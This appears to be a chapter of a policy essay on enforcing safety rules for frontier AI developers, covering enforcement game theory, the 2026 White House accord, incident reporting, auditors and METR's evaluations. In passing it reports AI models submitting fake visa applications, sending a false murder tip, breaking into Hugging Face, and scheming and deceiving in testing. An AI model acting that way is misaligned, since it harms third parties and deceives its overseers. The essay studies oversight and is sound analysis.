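Suppose the developer in the running example releases its model when only safeguard A has passed its test. Officials would first ask it to withdraw the model and finish testing. If it stalled, they would send a formal warning, then fine the developer, then suspend the model, and finally bar the developer from releasing others. If it cooperated at any point, they would go back to talking.

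### Enforcement as a repeated game

The logic comes from John Scholz, a political scientist who modelled enforcement as a repeated game between a firm and a regulator. In each round the firm complies or cheats, and the regulator trusts the firm or polices it strictly. When the regulator trusts it, the firm gets 5 for cheating and 3 for complying, so in a single round it does best by cheating. The firm gets only 1 if it cheats and the regulator polices it strictly.

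Repetition can change that. Let *w* be the value the firm puts on the next round compared with this one, so that at *w* = 0.9 a payoff next round is worth 90% of the same payoff now. A firm that always complies earns 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A firm that cheats gets 5 once, loses the regulator's trust for good, and earns 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good when

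3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*),

which simplifies to *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. A firm that values the next round at half of this one or more will therefore cooperate.

The result depends heavily on how severe the punishment is. The table holds the 5 and the 3 fixed and changes only what the firm earns once the regulator stops trusting it.

| Firm's payoff in each round of conflict | Lowest *w* at which complying pays |
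|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 3 | None |

A firm that does nearly as well in conflict with the regulator as in cooperation will cooperate only if it values the future almost as much as the present. If it does equally well either way, no amount of patience is enough to make it cooperate.

Forgiveness weakens deterrence. If the regulator goes back to trusting the firm after two rounds of strict policing, *w* has to be at least 0.62 to deter cheating. If it forgives after a single round, any firm that discounts the future at all gains by cheating. So a regulator that wants to forgive quickly, as the theory recommends, needs a harsher punishment.

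For frontier AI, *w* is probably low. It reflects a developer's patience and the chance that there will be a next round under the same rules. A developer might value next year at 90% of this year but see only an even chance that the current policy will last until then. Its *w* would be 0.45, below the threshold of 0.50, so it would cheat. Racing also raises the reward for cheating. If beating a rival to market were worth 9 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 0.75.

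### Tests and criticisms

Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen and Christine Parker tested the theory in *Testing Responsive Regulation in Regulatory Enforcement* (2009), using a survey of large Australian businesses about their dealings with the competition and consumer regulator. They found that responsive enforcement had some of the predicted effects, but these were modest and did not appear on every measure. The businesses were reporting their own conduct and their memories of how officials had treated them, and a firm that resented an investigation may well remember the officials as harsher than they were.

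An earlier study by Parker, *The "Compliance" Trap* (2006), examined the same regulator's campaign against price-fixing cartels. Many business people did not think the conduct was morally wrong, so they saw heavy penalties as unfair and complained to politicians. A regulator in that position can lose the power to impose the sanctions at the apex if it uses them. AI developers have powerful allies in Washington, and an agency that shut down a popular model over a danger few voters believed in would run the same risk.

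Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), object that the pyramid responds only to the firm's willingness to cooperate. A firm may fail to respond because it is disorganised, because competitors are pressing it, or because another agency is telling it something different. The regulator may lack the staff, legal powers or political support to escalate, and after fining a firm it may find friendly conversation hard to resume. Baldwin and Black want regulators to take account of all this, to check whether their own approach is working, and to change it when it isn't.

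Their most useful point for AI may be that enforcement begins with detection. In the game, the regulator always finds out when the firm cheats. But outsiders cannot easily see how a developer tested its model, so a developer could cheat for many rounds before anyone responded.

### Harms too grave to wait for

Escalation takes time, and Baldwin and Black also note that it may be the wrong approach to potentially catastrophic risks. If the developer in the running example has published its model's weights, a request to finish the tests comes too late, because nobody can recall the copies. The game also assumes that the regulator can respond to cheating in one round by punishing it in the next, but punishment can't undo the harm from a large enough disaster.

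Braithwaite later answered that starting at the base is a presumption, which a regulator can override when the danger is serious. That seems right, and it means separating the power to punish a firm from the power to stop something dangerous immediately, whether or not the firm is to blame. The pyramid tends to treat these as one power. Punishment can wait until officials have tried persuasion, but a careful developer that discovers an unforeseen flaw might need to be stopped even if it doesn't deserve a fine. Persuasion would still suit most other problems, such as late reports and badly kept test records.

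### The White House accord

The American approach in late 2026 is mostly persuasion. On 29 September, after meeting President Trump, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

The accord has four parts. According to Duball, companies promise to set up controls to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models, and to give the staff who oversee them enough authority to keep the models from hacking into other systems. Outside assessors are to evaluate the companies, and an independent committee of each board is to review internal progress reports. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* adds that the accord leaves room for later federal legislation.

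Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters it was "a start". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute calls the agreement in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that leaves questions unanswered.

A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this gave it 120 days, or until about 12 February 2027, to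 settle how the government should handle the technology. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

The September accord had no dates, but on 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them from the White House's statement.

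| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

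The last item is worded more weakly than the others. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. The "minimum" standards are internal, and the accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. In the running example, if the auditor discovered that nobody had ever tested safeguard B, the accord would not give any official the power to act on that finding.

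The deadlines do make the accord easier to check. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting added "heft" to a nonbinding agreement. By New Year's Day anyone will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. Embarrassment is a real penalty for a company with no answer, but about the only certain one.

The one possible legal route is through the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised its compliance with the accord while ignoring it might face action. But the commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. Duball points out that Trump also left the commission out when he named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

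### The October order to report incidents

The task force's first action, a statement to all AI companies, sounded tougher. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. Police in Philadelphia said they had received a false tip about a murder from an Anthropic model. The task force's leaders issued their statement the next day, and *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) printed it in full.

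Under the statement, companies must:

- disclose incidents involving their models immediately;
- repair any harm;
- work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat;
- cooperate with federal and state law enforcement;
- put concrete safeguards in place.

"This notification and remediation process is not optional," the leaders wrote. But the statement cites no statute, does not define an incident and names no penalty. Although officials call it a mandate, legally it looks more like a strongly worded request than an order. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms. Michael is to build the system companies will use to report.

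The demand is broader than California's SB 53, which probably would not require a report on fake visa applications because nobody died or was injured. It is also vaguer, because it requires companies to report "immediately", while SB 53 gives them 15 days. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and notified the government roughly two weeks later, and it is unclear whether that counts as "immediately".

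The leaders also warned that delay and inadequate correction "will not be tolerated". According to the theory, a threat like this helps only if the regulator can carry it out. If a developer reports late and nothing happens, its rivals will learn that the warning is not enforced.

### Does the government clear models before release?

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, set up a voluntary scheme. The National Security Agency's director decides which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.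 Because the test considers only hacking abilities, it would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it helped people make biological weapons.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. By then, declining had become riskier. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic switched the models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. The company considered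 the problem narrow and said officials had not given it detailed written support for their position.

Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. By then OpenAI had limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request. NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026) describes a memo in which Sam Altman told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said this arrangement should not become the default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

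*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC story republished by ChinaTechNews, cites two people who said the administration was deciding which companies could use new models. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

The voluntary framework that the June order called for was ready in early August. It exempts American companies' open models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the danger, since nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework is most likely to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that executives think skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone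 raised a safety concern afterwards. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not published the framework by 13 October.

Critics from different political camps call the result de facto licensing. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the move against Anthropic implicitly threatens every future model. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank usually friendlier to industry, had reached much the same conclusion in June.

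The government held back the general release of GPT-5.6 and then allowed it, whatever officials call that. It is less clear that every leading model now goes through the same process, because the rules are secret and the public evidence is mostly from June and July.

Export controls give the Commerce Department power over foreign access to a technology, but no statute gives the White House a general power to approve AI models, and the June order claims no such power. The legal website Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without a statutory basis. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and a developer has good reason not to sue if it needs officials' goodwill for its next release.

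### The pyramid in December 2026

Put together, these powers make an odd pyramid. The table starts at the apex and ends at the base.

| Level | What exists for a US developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of a licence | Nothing, because developers do not need a licence | |
| Removal of a model | Export controls | Cover foreign access only, with no published criteria |
| Loss of government business | The Pentagon's power to name a company a supply-chain risk | The Pentagon has used it in a dispute over contract terms |
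| Damages and court orders | California's lawsuit and private lawsuits | Slow, and usually follow the harm |
| Civil penalties | SB 53, with New York's law to follow in January | Small |
| Warnings | The October statement on incidents | No stated legal basis or penalty |
| Persuasion | The accord and voluntary testing | Depends on goodwill |

Bills now before Congress or in draft would fill the top row. The government already has a severe power near the top, which it used to take two of the world's most capable models off the market with one letter. But that power is not connected to the levels below it. The theory assumes that a firm can avoid the apex by cooperating, but developers have no published standard to follow in doing so. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

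This unpredictability weakens deterrence, even when the sanction is severe. In Scholz's game, the firm complies because cheating leads to punishment and complying does not. If officials were as likely to shut down a careful developer as a careless one, the threat would give both a reason to stay on good terms with the White House but no reason to be careful.

### What a fine would have to be

SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. That is about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest developer the law counts as large, which has revenue of $500 million a year. The leading developers have annual revenues in the tens of billions of dollars, and a company with revenue of $40 billion takes in $1 million roughly every 13 minutes.

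Deterrence depends on how the penalty compares with the gain from cheating. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by skipping the test of safeguard B and releasing its model a month early, and there is a 25% chance that the state finds out and wins in court. The expected penalty for one violation under SB 53 is $250,000. The penalty would have to be $400 million for the expected penalty to equal the gain. The attorney general could allege several violations, but would need 400 to reach that amount.

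In Scholz's game, the gain from cheating is 2 points, so here one point is worth $50 million. A $1 million fine in every later round would reduce the firm's payoff from 3 to 2.98. Even if the state always caught cheating, the firm would have to value the next round at 99% of this one for complying to be worthwhile. SB 53's fine is therefore very close to the bottom row of the earlier table, where no amount of patience makes complying worthwhile. European fines, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, are much larger.

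In 1981, the legal scholar John Coffee described a "deterrence trap", in which the fine needed to deter a hard-to-detect offence can be more than the company is able to pay. American AI fines are far below what companies can pay, so legislators could raise them a long way. But no fine could match the harm from a pandemic, which is why responsive regulation puts removal from business at the apex.

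The calculation leaves out reputation and treats the company as a single calculating person. Many executives would hate for a court to find that they had broken a safety law, whatever the fine. SB 53 is therefore probably more effective than the calculation implies, particularly with companies that market themselves as careful.

### Lawsuits, contracts and public anger

Other pressures might stand in for a licence that the state could revoke. Lawsuits have the most potential, because damages can be far higher than SB 53's maximum penalty and a judge can order a company to change how it works. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a class action against the company alleges that the break-in violated the state's computer fraud law and that the agents' autonomy is no defence. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable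 legal claims". But someone generally has to suffer harm before suing, and cases take years, so lawsuits may do little to deter a developer that expects to win the AI race before a verdict.

The government could refuse to buy from unsafe developers, but its one prominent use of this kind of power had a different purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, and The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company has asked for a rehearing. Whatever the legal merits, other developers saw the government punish a company for insisting on limits. A procurement ban could support safety rules only if officials tied it to breaches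 of those rules.

Public anger works faster. It helped bring the chief executives to the White House in September, and OpenAI's August pause came while the break-in was still news. But people get angry only about events they can see, and their anger fades. It also falls on whoever reported the incident, which may lead companies to report less. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications itself, a stern public statement used the company as its example.

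None of these can keep a particular model off the market before it hurts anyone, under a rule the developer knew in advance and with a right of appeal. A regulator with a licensing power can. Anthropic called for such a power in June and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

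### Has persuasion worked without an apex?

One objection is that developers have already done a good deal without a licence that can be revoked. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, before any order. Five developers let the federal testing centre evaluate their models. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at officials' request, and six companies have accepted deadlines for hiring auditors. If persuasion achieves this, the power to revoke licences may be unnecessary, and a president could abuse it.

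Some of these examples are weaker than they look. OpenAI agreed to a request to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to pull its best models, so it had just seen what officials could do. The accord and its deadlines came even later. These events fit Ayres and Braithwaite's claim that people listen more closely to a regulator that can impose severe penalties, even if the penalties are improvised.

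Anthropic's restraint in April is better evidence, because no such threat existed then. Its report to the State Department is also better evidence, because it came before the task force demanded such reports. Braithwaite's research with Toni Makkai on Australian nursing homes also supports gentle methods. Homes improved more when inspectors disapproved of bad practice but treated staff with respect, although the government could withdraw a home's funding.

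Still, even if persuasion works with willing companies, responsive regulation keeps a sanction in reserve for a company that has decided not to cooperate. Promises from the others achieve less if that company can go ahead without them, and Anthropic gave up its pause commitment for roughly this reason. Abuse is also a real danger, but the present arrangement does little to prevent it, since the government can already take a model off the market without publishing its criteria or explaining its decision.

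## Third parties who check the firm and the regulator

Responsive regulation asks officials to deal with the same firms for years, trusting those that cooperate and forgiving those that improve. Officials who do this may start to put the firm's interests before the public's, which scholars call capture. Capture seldom involves bribery. An official may depend on the firm for information, hope to work there one day, or like its staff. Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the same relationships make both cooperation and capture possible. An agency could rotate its officials to prevent capture, but then they would never build the trust that persuasion needs.

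### A third seat at the table

Their answer is tripartism, in which the law gives a public interest group all the information the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and the same standing as the regulator to sue the firm. If an official in the running example were about to accept a weak test of safeguard A, the group would have seen the results, could object at the meeting, and could sue the developer if the official accepted the test anyway.

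The simplest model comes from workplace safety, where workers elect a safety representative who knows the site and faces its dangers. In the Australian state of Victoria, these representatives can order an employer to fix a hazard, and the employer must comply or ask an inspector to review the order.

A third party makes it more expensive for a developer to capture its regulator. Suppose a lenient decision is worth $10 million to the developer, and winning over the officials would cost $4 million in lobbying and well-paid jobs. If a group with the same information can sue, the developer must win that group over too. At another $4 million, capture would still leave a profit of $2 million. If two rival groups could also see the information and expose a lenient deal, and each cost the same to win over, the developer would have to spend $16 million to gain $10 million.

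Ayres and Braithwaite therefore want the group's position to be contestable, meaning that rivals can compete for it. Workers can vote out a representative who has grown too close to management, and a federation of environmental groups could give its seat to a different member. Without such competition, the firm needs to capture only one more organisation. The public would then have roughly the same protection as with the regulator alone, but the decision would look as if someone had scrutinised it.

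An overzealous group causes the opposite problem. If it sues over every lapse, a developer that reports an honest mistake to the regulator may end up in court, and will then report less next time. Judges can dismiss weak cases, and rival groups can promise to be more reasonable. But contestability probably works better against capture than against zeal, because groups that depend on donations may win support by promising to fight.

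Frontier AI makes outside checks harder because the checkers may need access to secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer's unreleased models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. Evaluators already attract attackers. METR's *Updates* lists two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though METR believes it lost nothing sensitive. A government could limit access to a few people with security clearances, but each restriction would leave fewer rivals able to notice if those people had been captured by the industry.

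### Checkers for hire

An auditor has a narrower job than a tripartite group. Illinois's auditors, for example, will report whether a developer followed its own framework. A tripartite group chooses what to challenge, and can challenge the regulator's decisions as well as the firm's conduct.

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, provide a general model that covers both hired and unhired checkers. In it, a regulator acts on its target through an intermediary, such as an auditor, a charity or another public agency, which may have expertise or access that the regulator lacks. The intermediary can also report back on how well the rules work. The main objection is that each added intermediary is another party that can be captured, especially if the target pays it. The model also fits much of American AI evaluation badly, because there is often no regulator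 for the intermediary to act for.

In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that the government license private regulators and require developers to hire one. Officials would set the outcomes, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of achieving them. A developer could switch regulators, but a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a system would cover.

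In one of their examples, which is close to the running example, the government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A panel of experts licenses companies whose tests justify high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help make biological weapons. The panel, not the developer, decides what "high confidence" means, and makes its criteria more specific as it learns.

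The main objection is that developers will prefer lenient regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite two warnings from recent history. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies had no formal government oversight and little liability for their mistakes. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to oversee Boeing properly. They reply that competing regulators would expose each other's cheating, and that the government could watch five or ten regulators more easily than a thousand firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading developers, so the government would not gain the advantage of having fewer organizations to watch. Hadfield and Clark also concede that two or three developers would struggle to support a competitive market for regulators.

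Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a government commission licenses private bodies to certify developers and audit them once a year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that users cause by misusing its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still be sued if its model escaped during testing, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from lawsuits over the Hugging Face break-in.

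The commission could discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by revoking that certifier's licence, which would end protection for every developer it had certified. Each developer would then have a reason to care about the others' conduct, much as nuclear operators did. But the commission might hesitate to use this power because it would also expose careful developers to lawsuits.

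The stronger objection is that the proposal removes a penalty for misuse, the risk that developers have the least reason of their own to prevent. If someone used a certified model to make a pathogen, the victims could not recover damages from a developer that had been merely careless. Ball answers that nobody can sue a telephone company over a fraudster's calls, and that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million. That limit would meet much of the objection, since developers could still be sued over catastrophes.

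### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes what happened when the researchers changed this arrangement.

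Working with the state's pollution regulator, they randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, above the usual price;
- a separate team returned to some of the factories and repeated the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

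Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest auditors.

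Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount compared with the usual differences between factories. Most of the cuts came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear because the regulator could close a factory and tended to save severe penalties for extreme cases. The experiment shows that auditors can produce almost worthless reports when factories choose and pay them. It cannot show whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements mattered most, because it introduced several changes at once.

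| | Gujarat's new system | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker? | Chance | Usually the developer |
| Who pays? | A central fund | Donors, taxpayers or the developer |
| Does anyone repeat the checks? | Yes, for a sample | Not routinely |
| Is there an agreed measurement? | Yes, with a legal limit | Rarely |
| Who can act on a bad result? | The state regulator | Mostly the developer |

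The White House accord gives companies until the end of December to engage an auditor and lets each company choose its own. The planned standards authority would accredit auditors, but there is no known plan for it to assign them to companies. Either scheme could copy much of Gujarat's system by collecting fees from all the developers and choosing their auditors by lot. There are so few qualified auditors that a developer might get the same one repeatedly, but it could not dismiss an auditor for being strict.

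The lack of an agreed measurement is harder to fix. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies do not yet make structured safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra works at METR, so this warning about how much evaluators can promise comes from an evaluator. Two honest evaluators of a model may disagree about what to measure, which is a more basic problem than the small errors an honest auditor can make in measuring a chimney's emissions.

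### Who lets the evaluators in

Outside evaluators of frontier models depend on developers in different ways.

| Evaluator | Who grants access to unreleased models? | Who pays? | Who controls publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | The developer | Donors, while developers supply free use of models | METR, subject to the developer's redactions |
| Apollo Research | The developer | Grants and commercial customers | Often the developer, in its own report on the model |
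| US and UK government institutes | The developer, by voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | The institute, within its confidentiality terms |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | The developer, which must by law hire one | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted version |

An evaluator can report unfavourable findings under these terms. In 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, which had schemed and deceived at high rates. Anthropic chose to publish that advice in its report on the finished model, but Apollo could not have stopped a release.

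Government institutes need no money from developers and can hold classified information. But Hadfield and Clark note that neither the American nor the British government requires developers to use its institute's tests. An institute also cannot independently check the government it belongs to. If the White House wanted to approve a favoured company's model, a federal testing centre could not easily object in public.

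### METR inside Anthropic

METR has had the deepest access so far. In September 2026 Anthropic promised evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and in October *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun to receive it. Anthropic also works with Accenture and SecureBio. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess.

The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

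METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions affected its findings, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That is a real safety concern as well as a commercial one, and readers cannot tell how much each contributed to any particular cut.

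The missing evidence matters because the published figures support different conclusions. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main public measure showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. A reader who prefers the lower number has to decide whether to trust METR's judgement about data that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

A British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that it could not provide the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". So nobody can repeat METR's measurements the way the second team did in Gujarat. Anthropic has handled redactions more openly before. When METR reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it assessed the reason given for each of the five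 redactions. It found that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although the passage was commercially sensitive.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wishes the report had fewer redactions but prefers a redacted report to none, and wants Congress to demand the full version. These preferences seem right. Even if the information is too dangerous to publish, that is a weak reason to withhold it from every legislator and from a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality terms.

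### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. A bank, by contrast, cannot send away the supervisors who work inside it by law, though Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to them.

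METR has also helped shape the safety frameworks that it now checks, and it admits that its position affects its work. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered several companies, METR said it relied on good relations with them. It let companies leave the exercise quietly, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solid nor important to its conclusions. It sent companies the draft a week before publication but did not seek their approval.

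METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic would not have wanted. In May 2026, METR said an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

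That review also revealed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in the private version it called a more than twofold speed-up plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have been the reason, but the timing suggests some influence.

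Gyges is therefore right that METR lacks power, but too dismissive of its usefulness. Money is also less of a problem for METR than it was for Gujarat's auditors, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. Its weak point is access, because only Anthropic can let it study Anthropic's internal data, whereas an evaluator that loses a client's fee can find another client.

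Rules on staffing could reduce the social ties. For his private certifiers, Ball suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from the board, and capping the proportion of staff who come from it. The cap would make hiring difficult, because most people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one or know people who do.

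### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

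The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three also said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher whose job includes talking to an evaluator can share more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have annoyed it. OpenAI has not published enough of its investigation for outsiders to judge. It did not end all dealings with METR. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which had found several new vulnerabilities.

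Whoever is right, an OpenAI employee now has reason to consult a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably not help, since they cover reports to the authorities and within the company. An access agreement could list what staff may discuss and bar the company from punishing anyone who keeps to the list. The evaluator could then report a breach of the agreement even if it could not reveal the information involved.

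### Does anyone meet the three conditions?

No organization today has the information, the seat in negotiations and the standing that tripartism requires. METR comes closest on information and has probably seen more at Anthropic than any official has, but only by Anthropic's invitation. METR's position is contestable only in the wrong way, because Anthropic decides who holds it and can bring in Accenture or another evaluator instead.

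Nobody outside government and industry takes part when the White House and a developer discuss a release, as they did over GPT-5.6, and there is often no formal negotiation to join. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A public interest group that believed a developer had ignored its framework could complain to the attorney general or the press.

Hadfield's *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) proposes a national register in which developers would confidentially tell the government how they built their most advanced models, what tests they ran, and what risks they know of. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying it, so officials could halt its sale by suspending the registration.

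The register would give officials information that they now get only if developers choose to share it, but it would not stop developers from capturing those officials. To prevent capture, a legislature would also have to open the register to an outside group with security clearance, let the group attend when officials decide whether to suspend a model, and allow it to go to court if they refuse to suspend it.

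## Regulator approval of company-written rules

An outside group can help strengthen a developer's rules before they take effect only if someone has the power to reject those rules. In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving regulators that power. Ayres and Braithwaite later expanded the paper into a chapter of their book.

Braithwaite started by comparing government inspectors with a company's own. At one American drug company's Australian subsidiary, one government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The company's headquarters sent three inspectors twice a year for more than a week, unannounced. The company's inspectors were better placed to find problems, but managers could ignore what they found, so Braithwaite wanted the criminal law to back up the company's inspectors.

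### The model, step by step

1. The law makes each company write rules to suit its own operations.
2. The agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Citizens' groups can comment, and the agency cannot accept anything below a minimum set by the legislature.
3. The company sets up an independent compliance group to monitor its staff and recommend discipline.
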